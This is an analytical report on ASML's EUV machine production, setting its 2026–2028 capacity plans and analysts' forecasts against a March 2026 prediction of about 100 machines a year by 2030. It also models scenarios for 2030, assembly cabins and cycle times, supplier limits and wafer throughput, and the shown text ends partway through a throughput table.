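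There is good evidence that ASML underestimated demand. In the annual report for 2025, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, writes that ASML at first expected AI to increase orders from only a limited group of customers. It saw the broader effect at the end of the year. Caution also made sense after orders had fallen far short of the 2022 plan. The same report warns of losses if ASML and its suppliers add capacity and demand then falls. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) points out that chipmakers also remember booms that ended badly. It quotes Elon Musk complaining that chipmakers are comfortable expanding only at a rate "much less than we would like".

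But suppliers can revise their plans much faster than they can build factories. In 2021 ASML aimed for 70 low-NA machines a year by 2025. Seven months later it was discussing 90 with its suppliers, according to Bits&Chips, because customers had begun sharing longer-term capacity plans. Its target for DUV machines rose from 375 to 600 at the same time. ASML never built 90 low-NA machines in a year, so the higher target isn't evidence that output can grow as fast as plans change.

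Customers were already changing their plans when Patel spoke. In January 2026 Fouquet reported a "marked step-up" in customers' medium-term capacity plans, according to Tom's Hardware, and said at ASML's press conference that bookings were at a record. In April he promised investors that ASML would avoid becoming a bottleneck "by all possible means", as Sterling and Vifflin reported for Reuters. By July customers had reserved nearly all of ASML's EUV output for 2027 and placed a substantial number of orders for 2028. These firm orders give ASML much less reason to discount its customers' forecasts.

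Customers should be able to afford such commitments. On Patel's figures, a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, and the EUV machines needed to make its chips cost $1.2 billion, or 2.4% as much. AI companies or chipmakers could pay suppliers in advance and take on part of the risk that demand falls, much as ASML has done for ZEISS. Because the sums are relatively small, the main obstacle is agreeing on who bears that risk.

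ASML also had some room to grow without new factories. After the pandemic, when it could meet only about half of demand, it prepared an expansion to activate later, and van Gerven described that expansion as fully under way in April 2026. Live in the Future, citing a July Reuters analysis, puts the theoretical maximum without extra factory space at 90 EUV machines a year. Patel's figure for 2030 is higher, so ASML would need more space or a shorter cycle time to reach it, and it had four years to arrange either.

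The forecast is therefore more reliable as a ceiling for the first two or three years than for 2030. Starting from 80 machines in 2027, Patel's growth rate of 9.5% gives 88 in 2028 and 105 in 2030. If committed orders let ASML and its suppliers grow by 20% a year instead, the totals would be 96 in 2028 and 138 in 2030. The difference grows from eight machines to 33 because most of the physical delays would be over by 2030 for any company that started expanding in 2026. To defend 100 as a ceiling for 2030, Patel would have to show either that suppliers would stay sceptical for several more years or that ZEISS couldn't make more than about 100 sets of optics a year in the buildings it had already begun. He offered some evidence that suppliers were sceptical in early 2026, but none that they would remain so, and he didn't estimate how many sets ZEISS could make.

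## April to December 2026: ASML's plan rises from 60 machines to more than 110

In April 2026, a month after Patel forecast a little over 100 EUV machines a year by 2030, ASML planned to make at least 60 low-NA machines that year and at least 80 in 2027. By October it was planning about 65 in 2026 and 85 in 2027, preparing for about 110 in 2028, and looking for ways to exceed that. It expected to do this in its existing buildings.

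### How the plan grew

In its April results, ASML (2026) reported that demand for chips was outpacing supply. Chipmakers were bringing forward their expansion plans for 2026 and beyond because their own customers were signing long-term agreements. The targets of at least 60 and at least 80 machines date from that month.

ASML made its largest revision in July, when it put its 2026 capacity at around 65 low-NA machines and said it was "planning" to add 30% for 2027 and "investigating" another 30% for 2028. These increases, which the press release gives only as percentages, work out to 84.5 machines for 2027 and 109.9 for 2028. Analysts on the investor call rounded these to 85 and 110, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, used the same numbers in his answers, according to Statementdog's transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Both numbers exclude High-NA machines, of which Dassen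 expected four or five in 2026.

In September, analysts at JPMorgan met Dassen and wrote that ASML was looking for ways to make more than 110 machines in 2028. Sterling, reporting on their note for Reuters, still gave ASML's figure for 2027 as at least 80.

On 14 October ASML said that it would not be able to meet demand fully in 2027 or 2028 (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026). It was therefore looking at how to raise its 2028 capacity beyond the second 30% increase, but it gave no new target, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The only number for the extra machines is in Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026), which reports that ASML is considering "perhaps a dozen more" than 110, or about 122 in total. The article doesn't attribute the number to anyone at ASML, so it is only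 a rough indication.

| Date in 2026 | Source | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | ASML | At least 60 | At least 80 | No figure | Planned |
| 15 July | ASML | Around 65 | 30% more (about 85) | Another 30% (about 110) | 2026 and 2027 planned, 2028 "investigating" |
| 14 September | JPMorgan, in Sterling | No figure | At least 80 | More than 110 | 2027 from ASML, 2028 an analysts' account of what ASML is looking into |
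| 14 October | ASML, in Tom's Hardware | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, possibly more | 2027 planned, 2028 and anything beyond 110 under investigation |
| 15 October | Khaleej Times | No figure | No figure | About 122 | Press report, not an ASML target |

Some press accounts have ignored the difference between planning an increase and investigating one. Sterling and Vifflin wrote in October that ASML had said in July it would raise capacity by another 30% in 2028, but in July ASML had only promised to look into it. Dassen himself was less clear by October. He referred to "our current planned levels of output in 2027 and 2028" but still described the second increase as something to investigate. ASML seems to have moved closer to committing to 110 machines a year, but it hasn't announced a commitment, so 110 is still a goal while 85 is the plan.

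### Is 2026 on course?

In a video interview published with its July results, ASML (2026) said it would be able to ship about 65 low-NA machines in 2026. Its capacity this year therefore equals its expected shipments, whereas in 2025 the two probably differed by 10 to 20 machines.

ASML's revenue forecast for 2026 is consistent with sales of 65 low-NA machines. The company expects EUV sales to grow by more than 45%, from €11.6 billion in 2025 to at least €16.8 billion. After subtracting four or five High-NA machines at €350 million each, this implies an average price of €232 million to €237 million for the 65 low-NA machines, about the same as in 2025. In the third quarter, ASML recognised sales of 17 EUV machines, low-NA and High-NA combined, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a pace of 68 a year, close to the combined total of 69 or 70 that ASML expects for 2026.

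The increase from 44 low-NA machines in 2025 to 65 in 2026 is 48%, a higher growth rate than ASML plans for 2027 or 2028. But some of the capacity for those machines already existed in 2025 but was unused for lack of orders. The increases for 2027 and 2028 have to come from new capacity, so the 2026 increase is only weak evidence that ASML can achieve them.

Dassen said on the July call that ASML's rate of production rises from quarter to quarter. If output grows by the same percentage every quarter and totals 65 low-NA machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, ASML would make about 18 in the last quarter of 2026, 23 in the last quarter of 2027 and 30 in the last quarter of 2028. By the end of 2028 it would be producing at a rate of about 121 machines a year, above that year's total of 110.

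On the same growth path, ASML would make 122 machines in the twelve months from about June 2028 to May 2029. To make 122 in calendar year 2028, it would have to run the whole expansion about five months ahead of schedule.

### More machines from the same buildings

An analyst on the July call asked whether ASML would need new clean rooms to make 110 machines. Fouquet answered that both 30% increases, the planned one and the one under investigation, relied on the existing site. The first phase of a new campus in Eindhoven will not open until 2029.

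ASML builds its machines in cabins, separate bays within the clean room. How many it can finish depends on how many cabins it has and how long each machine occupies one:

machines per year = cabins × 52 / cycle time in weeks

ASML is trying to improve both. The cycle time, from the start of work in the clean room to shipment, was about 22 weeks a few quarters before July, and Dassen was aiming for 15 or 16. A cabin can turn out 2.4 machines a year at 22 weeks, 3.3 at 16 weeks and 3.5 at 15 weeks, so meeting that target would raise output from the same cabins by 38% to 47%.

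The table gives the number of cabins each level of output would need, assuming that each machine stays in one cabin throughout and no cabin stands empty. ASML hasn't published its number of cabins, so the proportions matter more than the absolute numbers.

| Low-NA machines a year | Cabins at 22 weeks | Cabins at 16 weeks | Cabins at 15 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 28 | 20 | 19 |
| 85 | 36 | 26 | 25 |
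| 110 | 47 | 34 | 32 |
| 122 | 52 | 38 | 35 |

If ASML now makes 65 machines a year at 22 weeks each, the shorter cycle time alone would raise output to between 89 and 95, enough for the 2027 plan. Reaching 110 would also take 15% to 23% more cabins.

ASML expects to get those cabins by moving out prototypes and research machines. Dassen said it was finding another place for these so that every cabin could be used for output, but he didn't say how many cabins this would free. ASML may also have some spare room because it is selling only four or five High-NA machines a year, while its 2022 plan provided for 20 a year by 2027–2028. Fouquet said that ASML was optimising space across all its products, mostly for low-NA and DUV immersion machines, without reducing High-NA supply.

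These calculations depend heavily on how many weeks each machine took at the start. The 22-week figure dates from a few quarters before July, and ASML had been working to increase its output since then. If machines took an average of 19 weeks in 2026, ASML would be making its 65 in about 24 cabins and would need 34% to 43% more cabins to make 110. Moving out research machines might not free that many.

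The 110 figure is also higher than the 90 EUV machines a year that Reuters' July analysis gave as the limit without extra factory space. A shorter cycle time alone would take ASML to about 90, so the two figures may differ mainly in whether they count the research cabins. But ASML has published too little about its floor space for outsiders to check this.

Part of the time saving comes from testing less. According to The Next Web, Dassen thinks ASML can shorten its tests without harming quality, and he said customers were open to this. This is plausible because ASML already repeats its tests after rebuilding each machine at the customer's factory, so some of the earlier tests may be redundant. The risk is that ASML will miss more faults until the machine is at the customer's site, where they take longer to fix and keep installation teams from the next machine. ASML would then ship more machines,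 but chipmakers couldn't use them any sooner. Neither Dassen nor Fouquet said how many of the six or seven weeks come from shorter tests and how many from faster assembly.

ASML is also asking its suppliers to get more out of the equipment they have, as it is doing itself. Dassen said that ASML and its suppliers had already invested heavily in the parts that take longest to make, and were now making full use of those investments. He gave no figures for this either. These investments probably include those made for the 2022 plan. If so, that plan, which looked like a failure in 2025, is one reason ASML can expand so quickly now.

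### Is assembly the limit, or suppliers?

After meeting Dassen, the JPMorgan analysts wrote that the speed of EUV assembly, not the supply chain, limited ASML's output. In October, Fouquet also told investors that suppliers, including ZEISS, were not limiting output, according to Khaleej Times. Both statements contradict Patel's view that suppliers, above all ZEISS, would hold ASML back.

Both statements come from ASML, since the analysts were passing on what its finance chief had told them. ASML has reasons to say this, because investors worry less about a limit it can fix in its own clean rooms than about one it doesn't control, and customers are more likely to place orders for 2028 if they believe ASML can fill them. But ASML was also admitting that its own factory was the bottleneck, six months after Fouquet had promised shareholders he would prevent that. It could have blamed its suppliers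 to protect its reputation.

The statements are also hard to reconcile with ASML's annual report for 2025, which said that ZEISS SMT's capacity limited the number of machines ASML could produce. Both can be true if ZEISS's limit is somewhat higher than ASML's own assembly limit. Suppose ZEISS could make 100 sets of low-NA optics a year and ASML could assemble 65 machines. Assembly would limit output today, but the supply of optics would become the limit before ASML reached 110 machines a year.

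ZEISS agrees that it isn't the bottleneck (van Gerven, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*). But ZEISS is also a seller with a commercial interest in saying so, and it hasn't published its yearly capacity for low-NA optics, which would settle the question.

ZEISS recently had to cope with a sudden change in demand for DUV immersion machines. In 2025 ASML told ZEISS to prepare for far fewer than customers ended up wanting, Dassen said on the July call. As a result, ASML delivered few of them in the first half of 2026. Deliveries then recovered quickly. Tom's Hardware counts 45 immersion machines among the third quarter's sales, about a third of the 130 ASML expects for the whole year.

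So a supplier with enough factories can still hold up production because ASML ordered too few parts. Patel had this kind of excessive caution in mind, but here it delayed ASML by about half a year rather than several years. ZEISS was returning to a level it had already reached in 2025, when it supplied optics for 131 immersion machines. For EUV machines, ASML is asking it to go well beyond any previous level.

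I therefore accept ASML's account for 2027. The 85 low-NA machines it plans are fewer than the 90 that suppliers were preparing for after 2022, and ASML must already have ordered the optics for the machines it will ship in the first half of that year. I have less confidence in its account for 110 machines and much less for 122, since no supplier is known to have built capacity for that many.

Customers could also delay deliveries. ASML can't install a machine in a factory that isn't ready, and an analyst on the July call said chipmakers were short of clean rooms in 2026 but would have more in 2027 and 2028. Fouquet confirmed that customers wanted more output from their existing factories, which is why they were buying so many upgrades. If new factories open late, ASML may ship fewer machines than it can build, as happened in 2024.

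### How firm the orders are

By July ASML had nearly filled its 2027 low-NA capacity, but Dassen refused to say how many orders it had for 2028. He said that ASML didn't have orders for 110 machines. It was preparing to build that many because customers had indicated that they would want them, and he didn't intend to wait for the contracts. Sterling reported that by September most new orders were for EUV machines to be delivered in 2028.

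In July an analyst asked Fouquet whether 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would satisfy demand. He said they would, but added that demand for 2027 had not settled and that demand for 2028 certainly hadn't. Three months later ASML said that neither year's output would be enough. It hasn't said how large the shortfall is. The "perhaps a dozen more" machines it might be able to build in 2028 would be an 11% increase, but the shortfall may be larger.

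ASML now demands large down payments with its orders. Dassen called them "enough to hurt" if a customer later tries to cancel. This makes the orders much firmer evidence of demand than the market model behind the 2022 plan. Chipmakers mostly postponed their factories in 2024, and down payments may offer less protection against such delays. ASML hasn't published the terms, but a customer that takes its machine a year late may still keep its deposit.

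Demand also comes from more customers than it did in 2024, when AI benefited only a few of them. In July ASML expected its 2026 sales of machines to grow by more than 25% for advanced logic and more than 75% for memory. Logic makers were adding capacity for older generations of chips (5, 4 and 3 nanometres) while starting production of the 2-nanometre generation. High prices for ordinary DRAM and high-bandwidth memory had led memory makers to plan several very large factories, and the newest generations of memory need more EUV passes per wafer. If one company postponed a factory, others might well take its machines.

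Fouquet said in October that the largest buyers of leading-edge machines expected demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least 2028, because they were signing more long-term commitments with their own customers. These commitments depend on companies that build AI data centres. If those companies ran out of money, both the chipmakers' contracts and ASML's orders would be at risk, so the two aren't independent evidence of demand.

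Some investors expect just that. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said that trouble financing AI projects and a lack of electricity for data centres could hurt ASML, and that investors doubted the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029. ASML's shares fell by 5% the day after its October results, though the whole market was falling. Han Dieperink, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Aureus, which owns ASML shares, took the opposite view and called ASML itself the bottleneck.

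TSMC doesn't seem to be affected by the shortage. In July it said it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, and in October it kept its planned investment for 2026 at $60 billion to $64 billion. As ASML's largest customer, TSMC may have reserved its machines early, leaving memory makers and smaller customers to compete for the rest. It may also be planning for less growth than AI companies want, in which case AI chips would still be scarce even if ASML delivered everything TSMC ordered. TSMC made its July statement before ASML admitted it would fall short, so its expectation may have changed since.

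Demand from new and returning customers is the least certain. JPMorgan's analysts expected Intel to become "a meaningful customer again" in 2027, and described Terafab, Elon Musk's proposed chip factory, as a customer that was still "developing". ASML was nearly sold out for 2027 without Terafab, so its plan for 85 machines doesn't depend on an order from it. Such an order would matter more for 2028, because ASML still had machines to sell for that year.

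### The 2028 goal and the March forecast

Adding four or five High-NA machines brings ASML's goal for 2028 to about 115 EUV machines. Growth at Patel's rate would have given 88 that year, so ASML is aiming 31% higher. Its 2028 goal also exceeds Patel's figure for 2030.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast, all EUV (2028 from his growth rate) | 70 | 80 | 88 |
| ASML's figures, low-NA only | 65 | 85 | 110 |
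| ASML's figures with five High-NA machines a year | 70 | 90 | 115 |

The two sets of figures match for 2026 and differ by only ten machines for 2027, so almost all of the disagreement is about 2028, the year for which ASML has made no commitment. If ASML fell short by 10% to 20%, as it did from 2018 to 2021, it would make 88 to 99 low-NA machines in 2028, or 93 to 104 EUV machines in total. It would still be ahead of Patel's path and might already reach the level he expected in 2030.

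ASML would have to fall about a quarter short of its goal in 2028 to match Patel's path. That could happen if suppliers can't keep up or chipmakers postpone their factories again. But the forecast of at most 100 machines a year by 2030 now looks too low, because ASML says it has space for 110, and it would have two more years to solve whatever problems delayed it.

ASML will have to decide soon whether to go beyond 110 machines in 2028. The mirrors take about a year to make and assembly takes another 15 or 16 weeks, so ZEISS would have to start on the mirrors around March 2027 for an extra machine to ship in the middle of 2028. ASML plans to update its long-term outlook for investors on 10 June 2027. If ZEISS started making extra mirrors only then, the first additional machines would ship at the end of September 2028, too late to add many to that year's total.

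## Output in 2029 and 2030: published estimates and scenarios

ASML hasn't published a number of machines for 2029 or 2030. The last year for which it has given a number is 2028, when it hopes to make roughly 110 low-NA machines. For 2030 it has given only a range of sales. ASML (2026) told investors on its July call that it would update its longer-term views on 10 June 2027. On 1 December, AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie* (2026) still reported no new figure, even for 2028.

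Dylan Patel's forecast of a little over 100 EUV machines a year by 2030 seems to be the only public forecast of machine numbers that far ahead. Bank analysts probably have numbers for 2029 and 2030 in the models they give to clients, but the forecasts reported in the press stop at 2028.

### Analysts' forecasts in machines

Bank of America's analysts revised their numbers several times in spring 2026. In May they expected 22 low-NA deliveries in the last quarter of 2027, a rate of 88 a year, according to Rallies' *BofA Sees 15 High-NA EUV Tool Deliveries and €52 B 2028 Revenue*. Their full-year forecasts, as reported by AllMind, rise to 85 in 2027 and barely grow in 2028. By 4 June, after meeting ASML's head of investor relations, they thought capacity could pass 90 machines a year by the end of 2027 (Teleborsa, *ASML, BofA e Barclays alzano il target price*, 2026). In July ASML was looking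 into 110 for 2028, 26% more than Bank of America had forecast that spring. Since a forecast for 2028 can go out of date within a few months, forecasts for 2030 are unlikely to be precise.

In June, JPMorgan analyst Sandeep Deshpande argued that ASML could deliver more than 110 low-NA machines a year without new buildings, according to a Tom's Hardware report reposted by SoylentNews. Investors had assumed a maximum of about 90. In September, David Dai of Bernstein wrote that 110 was not a physical limit and that ASML could meet higher demand, according to dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft ASML auf 'Outperform'* (2026). Dai had just spoken to ASML's investor relations team, so his note is better evidence of ASML's beliefs than of its capacity.

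TD Cowen's estimate covers only 2027, but it implies a shortage that would push some demand into 2028 and 2029 unless customers gave up on it. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes the bank's analyst Krish Sankar, who expected TSMC to get 38 of 88 EUV machines that year and to want about 45. If other chipmakers were short by the same proportion, total demand in 2027 would be about 104 machines.

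Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* takes its machine numbers from ASML's July plan. The table includes them because Morningstar also thought the second 30% increase was very likely to go ahead.

| Forecaster | Date | What the figure counts | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | March 2026 | Probably all EUV, per year | A little over 100 by 2030 |
| Bank of America, in AllMind | Spring 2026 | Low-NA shipments | 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027, 87 in 2028 |
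| Bank of America, in Rallies | May 2026 | High-NA deliveries | 15 in 2028 |
| Bank of America, in Teleborsa | June 2026 | EUV capacity, as a yearly rate | More than 90 at the end of 2027 |
| JPMorgan, in SoylentNews | June 2026 | Low-NA capacity without new buildings | More than 110, no year given |
| Morningstar | July 2026 | Low-NA capacity | 85 in 2027, 110 in 2028 |
| TD Cowen, in Lapedus | July 2026 | EUV machines available | 88 in 2027 |
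| Bernstein, in dpa-AFX | September 2026 | Low-NA capacity | 110 in 2028, possibly more |

High-NA machines could add more to the total in 2029 and 2030 than they do now. ASML expects to ship four or five in 2026, and Bank of America expected 15 in 2028. In the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Fouquet says that Samsung will start using them in high-volume manufacturing in 2028 and TSMC around 2030. Sterling's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reports that JPMorgan's analysts also expected adoption to start in 2028 but to matter more in the next decade. A count of all EUV machines for 2030 might therefore be 15 or 20 higher than the low-NA count. But the extra High-NA machines would need clean-room space and ZEISS optics that could otherwise be used for low-NA machines.

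### Forecasts in euros

ASML's sales range for 2030, €44 billion to €60 billion, dates from November 2022. When ASML confirmed it two years later, it expected spending on EUV to grow at an average double-digit rate from 2025 to 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML reaffirms 2030 revenue targets*. The EUV part of the range was €22 billion to €32 billion. EUV sales should reach at least €16.8 billion in 2026, so ASML could reach that part of the range with growth of 7% to 17.5% a year from 2026 to 2030.

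ASML may reach its moderate scenario for 2030 by 2028. At 2025 prices, 110 low-NA machines and five High-NA ones would bring in about €27 billion that year, more than the scenario's €26 billion. The old range is therefore a poor guide to output in 2030, and ASML will probably raise it in June 2027.

In May, Bank of America thought ASML could raise the range to between €53.7 billion and €65.4 billion. In July, Morningstar expected sales of close to €70 billion in 2028. It thought sales could then grow by a high single-digit percentage in each of the next two years and exceed €80 billion in 2030 with little new capacity.

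Morningstar's forecast implies roughly 110 to 130 low-NA machines in 2030. If sales grew by 7% to 9% a year after 2028 and all the growth came from selling more low-NA machines, output would rise from 110 in 2028 to between 126 and 131 in 2030. If it all came from higher prices and service, output would stay at 110. Higher prices will probably account for a good part of the growth, since Dassen said in October that ASML had finished negotiating new prices with its main customers and that the full effect would come from 2028 on. The 110 to 130 range is the closest we have to a second estimate alongside Patel's, and it is higher than his even without High-NA machines.

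### The second campus at Eindhoven

ASML started building a second large manufacturing site, Brainport Industries Campus North, on 8 September 2026. It lies near Eindhoven Airport, about 7 kilometres from the main factories in Veldhoven. Xinhua's *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand* (2026) gives its size as 350,000 square metres, with room for up to 20,000 workplaces eventually. This is the area of the land rather than the factory floor, since CNA's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion* puts the plot at about 35 hectares. ASML hasn't published how much clean room it will build there or how many machines the site could make.

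The first phase will hold at least 3,000 employees, and ASML aims to complete it by 2029. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML begins building new 20,000-workplace Eindhoven campus*, reports that the first buildings will open in 2029, while IO+'s *ASML breaks ground on a 20,000-worker Eindhoven campus* (2026) says the first staff are expected in early 2028 and a working factory with clean rooms that year. Both could be right if ASML opens the buildings one at a time. ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028 rely on the existing site, so they don't depend on the earlier date.

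The campus would affect output mostly from 2030. Suppose its clean rooms had ten assembly cabins and assembly began on 1 July 2029 with a cycle time of 15 weeks. The first ten machines would ship in mid-October, and the cabins could produce about 35 machines in 2030. That would raise annual output from 110 to about 145. New production lines rarely run at full speed at first, so the gain in the first year and a half would be smaller.

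Most of the first 3,000 people at the new site will be from teams at ASML's existing sites. Their move will free space in Veldhoven, but ASML can use that space for extra machines only if it hires and trains more people. ASML also plans to give the new site a layout it calls a flow factory, which is meant to make assembly faster. It has given no figure for the time saved.

Several things could still delay the campus. Planning took three years, which was fast for the Netherlands, according to Omroep Brabant's *Bouw nieuwe ASML-campus feestelijk van start*. IO+ reports that opponents filed four objections to municipal and provincial decisions with the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. Three of nine landowners turned down the city's offer and faced expropriation. The province granted the site's nitrogen emissions permit in March, but the site also needs more electricity,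 so the grid operator TenneT has to extend a high-voltage station. A long delay seems unlikely because ASML has strong political support, including €2.5 billion of government money for housing, infrastructure and the grid in the region. But even a one-year delay would remove most of the campus's contribution to output in 2030.

Morgan Stanley wrote that the campus "needs to be the start of a multi-phase build-out" to remove doubts about capacity. If a second phase also took about three years to build, ASML would have to start it in 2027 to get any machines from it by the end of 2030. Later phases could go faster, since ASML has already done the planning.

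### Suppliers and early orders

Jacobs reports that ASML has also expanded clean rooms in the United States, Germany and South Korea, and expected to invest about $2.2 billion in property and equipment in 2026. Its senior managers now oversee suppliers' expansion directly. ZEISS needs the most time to expand. Its building work at Oberkochen has been so slow that optics for 2030 will have to come almost entirely from sites it has already started or finished, though it can still add equipment and shifts there.

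Suppliers would find it easier to invest if ASML had firm orders for 2029 and 2030. Some customers want to place them, but ASML is holding off while it works out how many machines it can build and whether customers' factories will be ready. Dassen told analysts in October that ASML didn't want to fill those years with orders from three customers and then have to tell a fourth "sorry, we're sold out", according to Khaleej Times. ASML's concern about selling out is a sign of strong demand, but customers who have only expressed interest have paid nothing and can change their minds at no cost.

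Bernstein estimated ASML's order backlog at about €56 billion at the end of September, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML NV Outperform* (2026). That is 44% more than at the end of 2025. ASML is on course to sell about €32 billion of machines in 2026, not counting service and upgrades. At that rate, the backlog would last about 21 months. It would run out around the middle of 2028, or sooner if ASML speeds up as planned, so there is no firm demand yet for 2029 or 2030.

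### Three scenarios

The three scenarios below are arithmetic, not forecasts. They count only low-NA machines and start from ASML's figures of 65 for 2026 and 85 for 2027. In the first, ASML makes 110 machines in 2028 and output stays at that level. In the second, it makes 12 more in 2028, and output stays at 122. In the third, it makes 110 in 2028, and output then grows by 30% a year.

| Scenario | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Five-year total |
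|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 110 | 65 | 85 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 480 |
| Flat at 122 | 65 | 85 | 122 | 122 | 122 | 516 |
| 30% growth continues | 65 | 85 | 110 | 143 | 186 | 589 |

To get the number of machines in place, we add those that chipmakers had at the end of 2025. The total of about 325 EUV machines includes High-NA machines and early models. Low-NA deliveries since 2018 come to about 294, and chipmakers use some of those for research, so 250 to 300 is a reasonable range for this starting number. The last column of the next table counts each machine delivered during 2030 as half a machine, because on average it works for only half the year.

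| Scenario | Low-NA machines in place at the end of 2030 | Average in place during 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at 110 | 730–780 | 675–725 |
| Flat at 122 | 766–816 | 705–755 |
| 30% growth continues | 839–889 | 746–796 |

These totals assume that chipmakers retire no machines. Retirements have been rare, though a chipmaker short of clean-room space might replace its oldest EUV machines with faster ones. High-NA machines would add about 25 to the totals if ASML sold five a year, and about 55 if it sold 15 a year from 2028.

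In 2030 ASML would make 69% more machines in the third scenario than in the first, but the average number in place that year would be only about 10% higher. The scenarios therefore differ much less in the chips printed in 2030 than in the chips printed in the years after. Patel's estimate of 700 machines by 2030 is a little below the first scenario. His growth path adds up to about 439 new machines over the five years, or 689 to 739 including existing machines.

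Flat output at 110 is more pessimistic than it looks, because ASML would have to slow down to make so few machines in 2029. With steady growth, it would end 2028 at a rate of about 121 machines a year. The second scenario is close to what would happen if ASML reached its 2028 goal and then kept producing at that year-end rate.

Continued growth of 30% a year would need much more than that. With a cycle time of 15 weeks, ASML needs about 32 cabins to make 110 machines in 2028, 41 to make 143 in 2029 and 54 to make 186 in 2030. It would need the nine extra cabins for the whole of 2029, when the new campus may only just be opening. With only 32 cabins, it would have to cut the cycle time to under 12 weeks in 2029 and about nine in 2030. ZEISS would have to supply 69% more sets of low-NA optics in 2030 than in 2028. Chipmakers would have to spend €43 billion on low-NA machines in 2030 at 2025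 prices, a third more than ASML expected from all EUV machines in its high scenario. This is possible, but neither ASML nor ZEISS has announced anything on that scale. An output of 110 to 145 machines in 2030 fits the published evidence better.

### What could keep output lower

A fall in AI investment is the most serious risk, because it would affect both logic and memory makers at once. Khaleej Times reports that the cost of insuring against defaults in the US technology sector reached a record in October, and that higher interest rates could make large data centres harder to finance. In the same week, according to Jacob's *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, chip shares fell worldwide after Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, compared investors' mood to a casino. Share prices are weak evidence about orders for machines, and ASML's orders were still growing.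 But chipmakers order machines more than a year before delivery, so a downturn in 2027 or early 2028 would be early enough to reduce output in 2029.

Morningstar has modelled a slowdown in which ASML's sales stop growing in 2029 and 2030 while customers absorb the machines they have bought. In a harsher scenario, if output reached 110 machines in 2028 and then fell by a fifth, as low-NA sales did in 2024, ASML would make 87 machines in each of the last two years and 434 over the five. That would leave 684 to 734 in place, only 6% fewer than in the first scenario. Even a serious downturn after 2028 would therefore come too late to change the 2030 total much.

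Shortages of electricity and clean rooms could limit output. If AI companies can't get power for new data centres, they will buy fewer chips, and chipmakers will need fewer machines. Chip factories also need power and finished clean rooms before ASML can install anything. TSMC, Samsung and the other large customers are all building at once, so they compete for the same builders and equipment. ASML's caution about orders for 2029 and 2030 suggests it takes these risks seriously.

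Skilled workers are scarce around Eindhoven. ASML is spending more on hiring and training, but Simone Jacobs reports that labour shortages remain a problem in the Netherlands. Jacobs writes in *ASML cleared to build second location in Eindhoven for 20.000 workers* that many local parties fear the new campus will push up house prices and strain health care, which would make it harder to attract people. In January ASML announced about 1,700 job cuts, mostly in the Netherlands. It aimed these at its technology and IT divisions, so they are weak evidence of how many people can assemble machines.

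A fire or a long power cut at a single site could also stop production. ASML assembles its EUV machines in Veldhoven, and ZEISS makes the optics at only two places in Germany. If Veldhoven closed for three months when ASML was making 110 machines a year, ASML would lose about 27 machines, less than 4% of those in place by 2030. An accident at ZEISS could reduce output more, because replacing a batch of mirrors takes about a year. The new campus will partly protect ASML against a fire in Veldhoven but not against a regional blackout.

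Export controls threaten ASML's sales more than its EUV output, because Chinese chipmakers already can't buy EUV machines. Bernstein estimated in November that a complete ban on selling DUV immersion machines to China would put 16% of ASML's current sales at risk, according to dpa-AFX. Such a ban would leave ASML with less money to invest, but the company could use some of the freed factory space for EUV.

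### Signs that would favour each scenario

ASML's investor meeting in June 2027 should be the best test of these scenarios. If ASML still described even the second 30% increase as something to investigate, or if customers had begun to postpone deliveries, output of 110 machines a year or fewer would become the most likely. Low-NA deliveries would then level off at 27 or 28 a quarter by late 2028.

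To reach 122 machines in 2028, ASML would have to confirm the extra machines in early 2027, so that ZEISS could start on the mirrors in time. ASML's cycle time should be near 15 weeks by the end of 2027. It would then have to deliver an average of about 30 low-NA machines a quarter across all of 2028.

Continued growth of 30% would show up first at the suppliers. For a machine to ship in mid-2029, ZEISS would have to start making its mirrors around March 2028, after buying the equipment and training the staff. In June 2027, ASML would therefore need to announce a 2029 target above 140 machines, and it would probably have begun taking orders with down payments for that year. Clean rooms on the new campus would have to be working by early 2029, with the next phase already under construction. If none of this has happened by early 2028, ASML will not be able to make 143 machines in 2029.

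## More wafers from the same number of machines

The totals above count every low-NA machine as one, whether ASML delivered it in 2019 or will deliver it in 2030. But newer machines expose more wafers an hour, and newer chips need more exposures per wafer. The number of wafers chipmakers can finish in a year depends on both:

finished wafers = machines × wafers exposed per hour × hours worked / EUV passes per wafer

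Counting machines therefore understates the growth of capacity when each machine processes more wafers per hour, and overstates it when each wafer needs more EUV passes. In mid-2025, for example, ASML (2025) expected its customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity that year than in 2024 with about the same number of machines, because the new NXE:3800E was faster. Sales of low-NA machines rose only from 42 in 2024 to 44 in 2025.

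### How fast each model works

In April 2026 ASML (2026) said it had raised the throughput of the NXE:3800E, its current low-NA machine, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, and the specification of the next model, the NXE:3800F, from 250 to 260. ASML will deliver only small quantities of the 3800F in 2027, according to the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, so most of the benefit from that model will come from 2028 on. In the table, later models are from the roadmap in Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*, and the speeds of today's High-NA machines are from Malik, in *The Future Of EUV*.

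| Machine | Type | Specified wafers per hour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E | Low-NA | 230 | In use |
| NXE:3800F | Low-NA | 260 | 2027 |
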